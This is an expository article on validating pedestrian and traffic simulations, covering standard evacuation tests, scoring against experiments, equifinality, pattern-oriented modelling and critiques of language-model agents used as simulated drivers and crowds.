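Developers often run the tests on their own products. Arup did so in *Verification Testing of MassMotion 11.8 for IMO Circ 1533 / NIST TN 1822* (2024), as did TraffGo in *Certification PedGo and AENEAS*, which follows the revised IMO guidelines. Zhou, Klein and Mayer tested their own simulator on the RiMEA scenarios in *Guideline for Crowd Evacuation Simulation*.

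Most of the tests are verification tests. In the first IMO test, a person with a set speed of 1 m/s has to cover a 40 m corridor in 40 seconds. In a model that divides the floor into cells, a walker's speed can depend on the corridor's angle to the grid, so Ronchi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the corridor turned by 45°. Other tests check that people don't cut through a wall at a corner, that they start moving at the assigned time, and that smoke slows them down as specified.

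Ronchi and colleagues classify seven of their 17 tests as tests of emergent behaviour. Two of these involve only one or two people choosing between exits. The table lists the other five, plus an IMO test in which a large room empties.

| Test | What happens | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counterflow | 100 people walk through a corridor 2 m wide, against 0, 10, 50 and then 100 others | The more people come the other way, the longer it takes |
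| Congestion | 100 people leave a room through a corridor that leads to stairs | Queues appear at the room's exit and at the stairs |
| Door | 100 people leave a room by a door 1 m wide | The flow stays below a set maximum, for example 1.33 people per second |
| Group | Five people belong together, and one of them is slower | They reach the exit within 10 seconds of each other |
| Wheelchair user | 24 people share a ramp with a slower person who takes up more than half its width | The others take longer than without this person |
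| Large room (IMO) | 1,000 people leave by four doors, then by two | The time roughly doubles |

Only the door, group and large-room tests have numerical criteria, and Ronchi and colleagues describe the 10 seconds in the group test as arbitrary. A model passes the counterflow test whether the delay is one second or ten minutes, and whether or not the two streams form lanes. None of the 17 tests requires lanes or stop-and-go waves. Ronchi and colleagues call for further tests of flow patterns and the amount of congestion.

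The test sets only a maximum for door flow. At the limit of 1.33 people per second, 100 people need at least 75 seconds to leave. A model with a flow of 0.73 per second, the rate to which Helbing and colleagues fitted the social force model, also passes, although the same 100 people then need 137 seconds. A model in which people got permanently stuck in the doorway would pass too. The limit protects designers from software that empties buildings too fast, but comparing two exits requires an accurate flow. If the program itself caps the flow at the door, the test checks only that the cap works.

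RiMEA includes a more demanding test of flow that compares the simulation with Weidmann's fundamental diagram, but a handbook curve may not fit the people in a particular building.

Passing standard tests doesn't guarantee that a program can predict what will happen in a particular situation. Thunderhead Engineering, which makes the evacuation program Pathfinder, warns in *Pathfinder Verification and Validation* that the program "may or may not have predictive capability" in specific circumstances and that an informed user should evaluate all results.

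### Scores from experiments

*Automated Quality Assessment of Space-Continuous Models for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Kurtc, Chraibi and Tordeux, 2018) combines both kinds of test in one score. A model that fails any verification test scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how well the model reproduces the relation between density and speed in six experiments: single file, one-way and two-way corridors, a corner, a bottleneck and a T-junction.

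For each experiment, they sort the measurements into $N$ density ranges and compare the distributions of speed in each. The distance $D_j$ for range $j$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of people at or below each speed. The result for the experiment is

$$v=1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j D_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of measured and simulated points in the range. Unlike a comparison of averages, this takes account of how much speeds vary at the same density.

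In the single-file experiment, two models with different kinds of random noise scored 0.87 and 0.89 when the researchers used 20 density ranges. Both scores fell with more ranges, because each range contained few points, but the second model always scored higher. The score is therefore more useful for ranking models than as an absolute grade.

Kurtc and colleagues also lower a model's score if its parameters were tuned to only one of the six experiments, so that a result of 0.9 counts as 0.15. If one set of parameters is tuned to all six at once, the same result counts in full. The penalty is sensible for a model that needs new parameters in every corridor, but a model tuned on all the test data gets full marks. The score therefore measures how well one set of parameters can fit many situations, and validation would require a seventh experiment.

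Experiments can also supply the pass marks. For *Benchmarking Pedestrian Dynamics Models for Common Scenarios* (2025), Jain, Prawesh and colleagues recorded volunteers in four everyday situations: walking round an obstacle, swapping places with someone, overtaking, and getting through a maze of obstacles. They gave five force-based models the same starting points, goals and desired speeds. To qualify for scoring, a model had to complete at least 80% of the walks without getting stuck, leaving the area or overlapping something by more than half. The researchers then scored its paths, speeds and travel times against limits taken from the recordings.

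The best of the five models scored only 57.14%. None of the volunteers got stuck, and they hardly ever touched an obstacle. The benchmark has only one or two people moving at a time, so it provides little evidence about crowds, but it shows that commonly used models can fail at simple tasks when the pass mark is based on how real people performed.

### What the user adds

Two users can get different results from the same evacuation program because, in many programs, the user decides which exit each person takes and when people start to move. Part of the prediction is then the user's own guess. Ronchi and colleagues point out that a program that sends everyone to an assigned exit can't be validated on exit choice, because it doesn't predict exit choice.

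The user also decides which run to report. Most evacuation programs use random numbers, so each run gives a different evacuation time. Ronchi and colleagues note that some modellers compare the best run with the experiment, while others use the average.

Suppose a model's evacuation times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds and average a minute less than the time in a real drill. A single run has a 1.8% chance of coming within five seconds of the drill. Someone who runs the model 50 times has a 60% chance of getting at least one run that close, and could publish it as a nearly perfect match even though the model is a minute off on average.

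Averaging avoids this, provided there are enough runs. If $n$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, Ronchi and colleagues give the uncertainty of their average as

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n(n-3)}}$$

When $s$ is 30 seconds, this is 11 seconds for ten runs and about 4 seconds for 50. More runs can't make up for the lack of real data, though. Most buildings have had at most one recorded drill, and the same people might take a different time the next day.

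A blind prediction removes some of these choices. The modellers get the building plan and the number of people, and must hand in their results before they see what happened. They can't pick the run that fits best or adjust the walking speeds afterwards. If several people use the same program, the differences between their predictions also show how much the results depend on the user.

### New places, days and densities

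A model can pass a test on data it hasn't seen and still fail when conditions change, so how the test data differs from the tuning data matters. A different day at the same junction has different drivers but the same lanes and traffic lights. A new site also changes the layout, and a higher density may bring out behaviour that hardly occurred in the original data. Someone modelling a packed stadium should save the densest recordings for the test.

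In *Model Capacity Frontier*, researchers scored a simulation against camera recordings of a crowd dispersing from a graduation ceremony in a football stadium in 2025 and again in 2026. About 12,300 people attended. The researchers used 25 minutes of movement to compare how many people were in the area the camera captured clearly, where they were, and which way they walked.

For each of the three, only the worse year counted. A version wrong by 100 people in one year and 400 in the other scored 400, while one wrong by 250 in both scored 250. This makes it harder for a version to succeed by copying the peculiarities of a single day.

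The researchers began with a conventional model, in which people wait for a while and then walk to the nearest exit. They tried 512 combinations of parameter values within ranges that earlier research and the recordings could justify. In every combination, the simulated people's direction was off by more than 90 degrees on average, because many real people walked to the field or to more distant exits. The simulated crowd also left too quickly. The number of people in the area halved in about 8 minutes, compared with more than 11 in both recordings.

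Tuning within those ranges could not solve this, so the researchers changed the model. In the second version, a language model chose where people went and let families agree on an exit. In the third, families could also meet somewhere and stay a while before leaving. The table shows the median change in error from the conventional model for 16 parameter combinations that all three versions shared.

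| | Number of people present | Where they were | Walking direction (0 = same, 2 = opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a language model | 81 people worse | 0.91 m worse | 0.31 better |
| With meeting places as well | 223 people better | 0.45 m better | 0.13 better |

The second version had more realistic destinations but a less accurate count of people. In the conventional model, crowding at the nearest exits had delayed people, which hid part of the error. Once people spread out over more exits, the area emptied even faster. Someone who looked only at the count would have rejected an improvement and kept a model whose count was partly right by accident.

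The two later versions ran only once with each combination of parameters because language model calls are expensive. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance.

The researchers have also not yet tested the model on an unseen year. They used both years' recordings to decide what it lacked, and chose the meeting places partly from where people had gathered. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony, but that will take place in the same stadium, so a success there would not show that the model works in another one.

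## Right pattern, wrong mechanism

A simulated collective pattern can be right for the wrong reasons, just as the stadium model's count of people was partly right by accident. When different individual rules produce the same collective pattern, modellers call it equifinality. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe this as a familiar problem in agent-based modelling, where the patterns from different rules can be statistically indistinguishable.

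Suppose 200 people leave a hall through a door 1 m wide in 150 seconds, or 1.33 people per second. In model A, people squeeze through wherever there is room, so the flow grows in proportion to the width. In model B, each person politely waits 0.75 seconds after the person ahead before stepping through. Both models match the measured time and the queue. If the architect widens the door to 1.5 m, model A predicts 100 seconds and model B still predicts 150.

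The general argument runs as follows:

1. Different individual rules can produce the same collective pattern.
2. Rules that agree on the pattern can respond differently when something changes.
3. A model that reproduces the pattern may therefore contain a rule that gives the wrong response.
4. So a matching pattern is not enough to justify a prediction about the change.

The first premise is well supported. Charged particles in a liquid form lanes much as pedestrians do, and when ten car-following models were fitted to the same test-track recordings, none fitted clearly best. The second premise is only that responses can differ, and sometimes they don't. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that some collective patterns hardly depend on the details of individual behaviour. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, for example, very simple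 preferences are enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

A planner can check this by simulating the change in every model that fits the data. If models A and B had both predicted 100 seconds, the choice between them would matter much less, although both could still be wrong.

The social scientist Joshua Epstein argued in 1999 that nobody has explained a collective pattern until they can grow it from the behaviour of individuals. But he considered a rule that succeeds only a candidate explanation, because other rules may grow the same pattern. Choosing between the candidates takes further evidence, such as observations of what individuals do.

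### Several weak patterns at once

In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described pattern-oriented modelling, a way to narrow down the candidate mechanisms. The modeller checks whether a single model can reproduce several observed patterns at once, at different scales of space and time and at different levels, from the individual to the group. Many models may reproduce any one of these patterns, but each pattern must rule out some models.

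Three simple models can represent people walking in a two-way corridor. In the first, walkers go straight until they bump into someone, then step aside. In the second, everyone drifts to the right-hand side, regardless of who else is there. In the third, walkers look ahead and steer towards places with fewer oncoming people. The table compares the models with four patterns that researchers have observed.

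| Observed pattern | Bump and step aside | Keep right | Look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two people on a head-on course pass without touching | No | Yes | Yes |
| The position of the lanes varies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lanes form later if some people are distracted | No | No | Yes |

Lanes alone don't rule out any of the models. The second pattern rules out the first model and the third rules out the second, though reproducing either pattern by itself would not be impressive. The remaining model is still only a candidate, because "look ahead" could mean two metres or ten, and choosing between those distances would require a fifth pattern.

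If each pattern independently excluded half of the wrong models, four patterns would leave one in sixteen of them. Patterns with a common cause together exclude fewer. For instance, the speed of a wave on a ring road and the time it takes to go round count as one pattern, because each can be calculated from the other and the length of the ring.

Taillandier and colleagues argue that language models make this method harder to use. A modeller can read a hand-written rule, vary its parameters and discard the values that fail. A language-model agent's rule lies in the weights of a very large network and the wording of a prompt, so a faulty rule that produces plausible totals is much harder to find.

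### Language-model drivers on a ring road

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put 22 language-model drivers on a simulated 230 m ring, the same size as the ring where Sugiyama's 22 human drivers produced a jam. Every half second, each driver's prompt gives its speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and brake light, and the last five seconds of driving. The model, GLM-4-Flash, returns a short explanation and a speed change of up to 2 m/s. A run of five simulated minutes takes 13,200 model calls.

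The prompt, written in Chinese, describes a steady driver who aims for about 30 km/h and must never hit the car in front. It also includes an instruction to keep creeping at 5–10 km/h in slow traffic instead of stopping, so part of what happens inside a jam comes from the prompt.

A safety layer stands between the reply and the car:

- In normal driving, it turns the requested change into an acceleration and limits how abruptly this can vary.
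- Below 2.2 m/s, a hand-written rule for moving off replaces the request.
- If the gap is under 2.5 m and shrinking, the Intelligent Driver Model can impose a lower acceleration.
- If a collision is close, the car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

The language-model drivers depend on this safety layer to avoid collisions. In one trial run of each version, Qi and Guan counted no collisions with the full layer, 84 with a softer one and 7,848 with a minimal one. Speeds varied in all three runs, so the full layer isn't the only source of the unsteadiness.

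With the layer in place, stop-and-go waves formed. The cars averaged 19.6 km/h, and their speeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. Cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model alone kept a steady 28 km/h. Qi and Guan then ran six controls to find out what caused the waves.

| Control | Standard deviation of speed |
|---|---|
| 1. Random accelerations | 0.16 m/s |
| 2. Random accelerations that persist for a while | 0.37 m/s |
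| 3. Different headways and minimum gaps for each driver | below 0.001 m/s |
| 4. A half-second delay | below 0.001 m/s |
| 5. The optimal-velocity model (worst run) | 0.035 m/s |
| 6. Language-model drivers with less or more random replies | 1.97–2.18 m/s |

Qi and Guan conclude that none of the familiar causes explains the waves. They propose a new one, that language-model drivers in nearly the same situation keep making different choices, which shrinks the gaps between cars until someone has to brake hard. In 107 of the 600 decision rounds in one run, at least two cars with similar gaps and closing speeds made opposite choices. In one round, a driver with a gap of 5.47 m slowed slightly while another with a gap of 5.01 m sped up.

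The inconsistency is real, but the controls are too weak to exclude the other causes. The standard control cars have a time headway of 0.3 s and a minimum gap of 0.5 m, compared with the 1.6 s and 2 m that Treiber and colleagues call typical. At 30 km/h their desired gap is only 3 m, and the ring gives each car almost 6 m, so the road is uncrowded for them at a density where human drivers jam.

Such cars also damp disturbances strongly. Qi and Guan's published coefficients imply that a 44-second oscillation shrinks by more than a quarter at each car, and to less than a thousandth of its size after a lap. With Treiber and colleagues' typical values in the same formula, cars on this ring would crawl at about 9 km/h, and small disturbances would grow nearly threefold every minute and a half. The fourth and fifth controls therefore show that Qi and Guan's drivers are stable, but leave open whether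 ordinary instability could produce the waves.

The controls differ from the language-model cars in other ways too. Qi and Guan state that every car received small random accelerations, but several controls seem to have run without them. Their own noise tests suggest that these accelerations would produce a standard deviation of about 0.035 m/s, yet those controls stayed below 0.001. Another useful control would draw speed changes at random from the logged replies and pass them through the same half-second cycle and safety layer. If waves still formed, the written reasoning would not be needed to explain them.

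### Do the waves match human ones?

The waves travelled backwards at 18.7 to 19.0 km/h, close to the 20 km/h of the human jam. As with motorway jams, wave speed is a weak test, and this match also depends on how Qi and Guan measured it. They compared the speeds of cars three places apart. Comparing cars one place apart gave a wave speed of 14.5 km/h, and comparing cars five places apart gave 44 km/h.

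Qi and Guan attribute the first discrepancy to local noise and the second to cars being more than half a wavelength apart, where the method can confuse one wave with the next. But cars five places apart are separated by only 52 m, and half a wavelength is 115 m if one wave fills the ring.

The time between waves adds no evidence. Qi and Guan give 44 seconds, compared with 45 to 55 for people, but they calculated it by dividing the length of the ring by the wave speed. They also found that each car went through a cycle every 22 seconds and inferred that two waves were circulating, but one wave is enough to explain the 22-second cycle. The cars and the wave approach each other at 5.44 + 5.21 = 10.65 m/s, so a car meets a single wave every 230/10.65 ≈ 22 seconds. With two evenly spaced waves, it would meet one every 11 seconds. With only one wave, the spacing is the length of the ring, which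 is weak evidence of how far apart waves would be on an open road.

Other features differ from the human experiments. Qi and Guan estimate that about five cars stood still in the human jam while the other 17 drove at around 40 km/h. The language-model drivers have instructions to keep creeping, and the program caps their target speed at 30 km/h, so their traffic cannot show the same contrast between stopped and fast cars. They also jam too easily, at a threshold Qi and Guan put at 50–60 cars per kilometre, compared with 80–90 for people on the Nagoya ring.

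A modeller who required all these patterns together would reject the language-model drivers as a model of human drivers. The resemblance is mostly in appearance, and Qi and Guan claim only a qualitative match. They go further on safety, suggesting that limits on the share of such drivers should inform policy. In their mixed traffic at the highest density, all ten runs with six language-model drivers among 22 became congested. But the other cars were the same unusually tolerant control cars, so the limits could be quite different among human drivers.

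### Changing one thing

An intervention test changes one feature of a simulation, leaves everything else alone, and compares the response with that of real people or vehicles. For the two door models, an experimenter would send the same crowd through doors 1.0 m and 1.5 m wide. Model A would be favoured if the flow rose by about half, and model B if it did not rise. For traffic, an experimenter could make a single driver slow down for ten seconds and measure how the slowdown changes as it travels back through the line.

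Both versions of a simulation should start from the same state and, where possible, use the same random numbers, so that chance doesn't hide a small effect. Several rules may produce the same response, but the response is closer to what the engineer wants to know than a jam that merely looks right.

Qi and Guan made one such change by doubling the ring to 460 m and the number of cars to 44, which kept the density the same. With language models driving 27% of the cars, the small ring had become congested in all ten runs. None of the three runs on the large ring became fully congested, although speeds still fluctuated. Qi and Guan attribute the difference to the larger number of control cars that a wave has to pass on each lap. There is no matching experiment with people to show whether human traffic also calms down on a longer ring.

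*Interaction-aware agent-based simulation of customer trajectories in retail stores with transformer architectures* describes a learned model of shoppers that raises the same difficulty. When simulated customers arrived at shorter intervals and the shop filled up, they stayed longer and took longer routes. The direction of the change agrees with theories of how people cope with crowding. Checking the size of the change would require recordings of the same shop on quiet and busy days.

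### Virtual experiments with a learned crowd

Experiments with real crowds are expensive to repeat, so Minartz and colleagues propose running them inside a learned simulator, which they call NeCS (Neural Crowd Simulator). The work appeared in *Scientific Reports* under a new title, *Discovering interaction mechanisms in crowds via deep generative surrogate experiments* (Minartz, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025). The preprint describes the method in detail.

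The 55 hours of recordings from the Eindhoven platform date from April and May 2022. Minartz and colleagues split them into one-minute segments and kept those in which most people were heading for the exit. They used 80% for training, 10% for adjusting the model and 10% for the final test. NeCS simulates only the people walking towards the exit, while everyone else follows their recorded path. People enter and leave the simulation at the recorded times, so the number present always matches the recording.

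Before experimenting with NeCS, the team compared its minute-long rollouts with the test recordings in three ways:

- **Distributions:** NeCS reproduced the spread of walking speeds, including unusually slow and fast walkers. It also reproduced where people walked, with the stream dividing around a shop on the platform.
- **Neighbours:** The nearest person was usually 0.5 to 0.75 m to one side, as in the recordings, and people slowed down at the right rate as density rose.
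- **Time structure:** The team measured how much longer each path was than the shortest possible one, and how long a sideways movement lasted. Both agreed well with the recordings when the simulator drew accelerations with a little randomness.

Together these checks resemble pattern-oriented modelling. The third check also covers movement over time, which the two measures in the Edinburgh study did not cover. However, all the test data come from the same platform and include few dense crowds.

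For the virtual experiments, Minartz and colleagues needed to separate a walker's reaction to others from the wish to reach the exit. They asked the network for the acceleration of walker $i$ twice, once with the neighbours present and once without them, and averaged the difference:

$$\mathbf g_i=\mathbb E\left[\ddot{\mathbf x}_i-\ddot{\mathbf x}_i^{\varnothing}\right]$$

Here $\ddot{\mathbf x}_i$ is the acceleration with neighbours and $\ddot{\mathbf x}_i^{\varnothing}$ is the acceleration without them. A camera on a platform could not record the second, since nobody can remove the other passengers and replay the same moment.

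In the first experiment, the team tested NeCS on a case with a known answer. They placed two walkers 8 m apart, facing each other, at 100 places on the platform and ran each encounter 300 times. Walkers on a head-on course passed about 75 cm apart, as in an earlier study of real encounters, and those who already had plenty of room kept to their paths. The team had not trained NeCS separately on this task, although the recordings contain similar encounters.

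The second experiment had no measured result to compare with. A walker approached a group of 1 to 25 people standing still. In a simple social force model, every extra person adds to the repulsion. In NeCS, the walker's reaction stopped growing at about 12 people. A social force model that counts only the 12 strongest forces gave a similar curve.

In the third experiment, 18 people stood in a block and the team opened a gap in the middle. The reaction in NeCS weakened quickly as the gap widened. The model with 12 forces matched this only after the team also restricted it to people within 26.6 degrees of straight ahead. Minartz and colleagues conclude that pedestrians react to a limited number of people in a narrow field of view.

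They measured a network, so this is still a hypothesis about people, though a reasonable one. Other rules could produce the same curves, such as one in which people at the front of the group hide those behind them. The team also adjusted the strength of the force separately for groups standing in rows and groups scattered at random, which makes the match a less demanding test. A laboratory experiment with 6, 12 and 24 people standing in a walker's way would test the hypothesis directly.

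Minartz and colleagues stress that a virtual experiment is meaningful only if the training data contain similar situations. To check this for the second experiment, they counted how many people were within 5 m in front of each recorded walker. The counts cover the range from 1 to 25, but they don't show how often those people formed a compact, motionless group. Applying NeCS to a packed platform or a different station would go well beyond what the team checked.

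At every density, NeCS's walkers also come within 40 cm of each other more often than real people do. Real passengers seldom get that close, so the network had few examples of how they move apart again. Adding a weak repulsive force brought the collision rate close to the recorded one. The uncorrected version had passed most of the other checks, so an engineer interested in bodily contact would need to check the collision rate as well.

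### Societies of language-model agents

Reviews of language-model societies also find that plausible individuals don't guarantee a valid collective. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checks 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other and keep memories. Their prompts should not dictate the result, they should not be able to guess the experiment's purpose, and researchers should compare the outcome with data on people instead of an idealized theory. Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six.

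The categories most relevant here are small, and missing information further reduces the number of studies behind each percentage. Among the ten studies of crowd movement, 60% of those with enough information used data on real people, as did 62.5% of the 16 on evacuation. Both figures are well above the average of 36.1%. But the prompt steered the agents towards the result in half of the crowd studies where this could be judged.

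The ring-road study illustrates two of these problems. Its prompt mentions a famous set-up, a traffic-flow experiment on a circular track, and tells the drivers to creep in slow traffic. Recognizing the experiment would not be enough for 22 separate drivers to coordinate a wave, but the instruction to creep affects what the wave looks like.

Most of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed compared their results with real data, but fewer than half examined how much the agents differed from one another. Most of those that did found less variation than among people. In a game where players choose numbers, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but picked other numbers much less often than people do.

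Too little variety can make a crowd simulation wrong even when the average is right. Suppose 1,000 people leave an event at normally distributed times, and the exit can pass 100 people a minute. If the times have a standard deviation of five minutes, at most 80 people a minute arrive at the exit and there is no queue. With a standard deviation of two minutes, arrivals peak at 200 a minute and a long queue forms.

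In the traffic simulator GATSim, which Taillandier and colleagues include in their review, language-model agents plan their daily trips on a road network. Plausible peak spreading, in which some travellers move their trips out of the busiest period, has been used as evidence that the agents behave realistically. But the same pattern could arise because agents learn from the previous day's delays, because their profiles give them different working hours, or because the language model's replies vary randomly.

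A change to the road could help separate these explanations. If a new lane removed the rush-hour queue, agents who had been avoiding delays should move back towards their preferred times. Agents who travelled at different times because of their working hours or by chance would have no reason to change. The modeller could then compare the simulated shift with traffic counts from before and after a real road widening.

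The result should also hold under changes that ought not to matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Presenting the same personality in a different layout, such as a list instead of a paragraph, changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2. The same change shifted it by one point in another model.

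Ye and colleagues warn that a stable collective result can hide an unstable process. A simulated social network might always split into two camps while many agents end up in a different camp from run to run. Similarly, a crowd simulation might always send half the people to each exit, but send different people each time the modeller rewords the prompt. That simulation could predict how many people use each exit today, but it would be a poor guide to who will change course when one closes.
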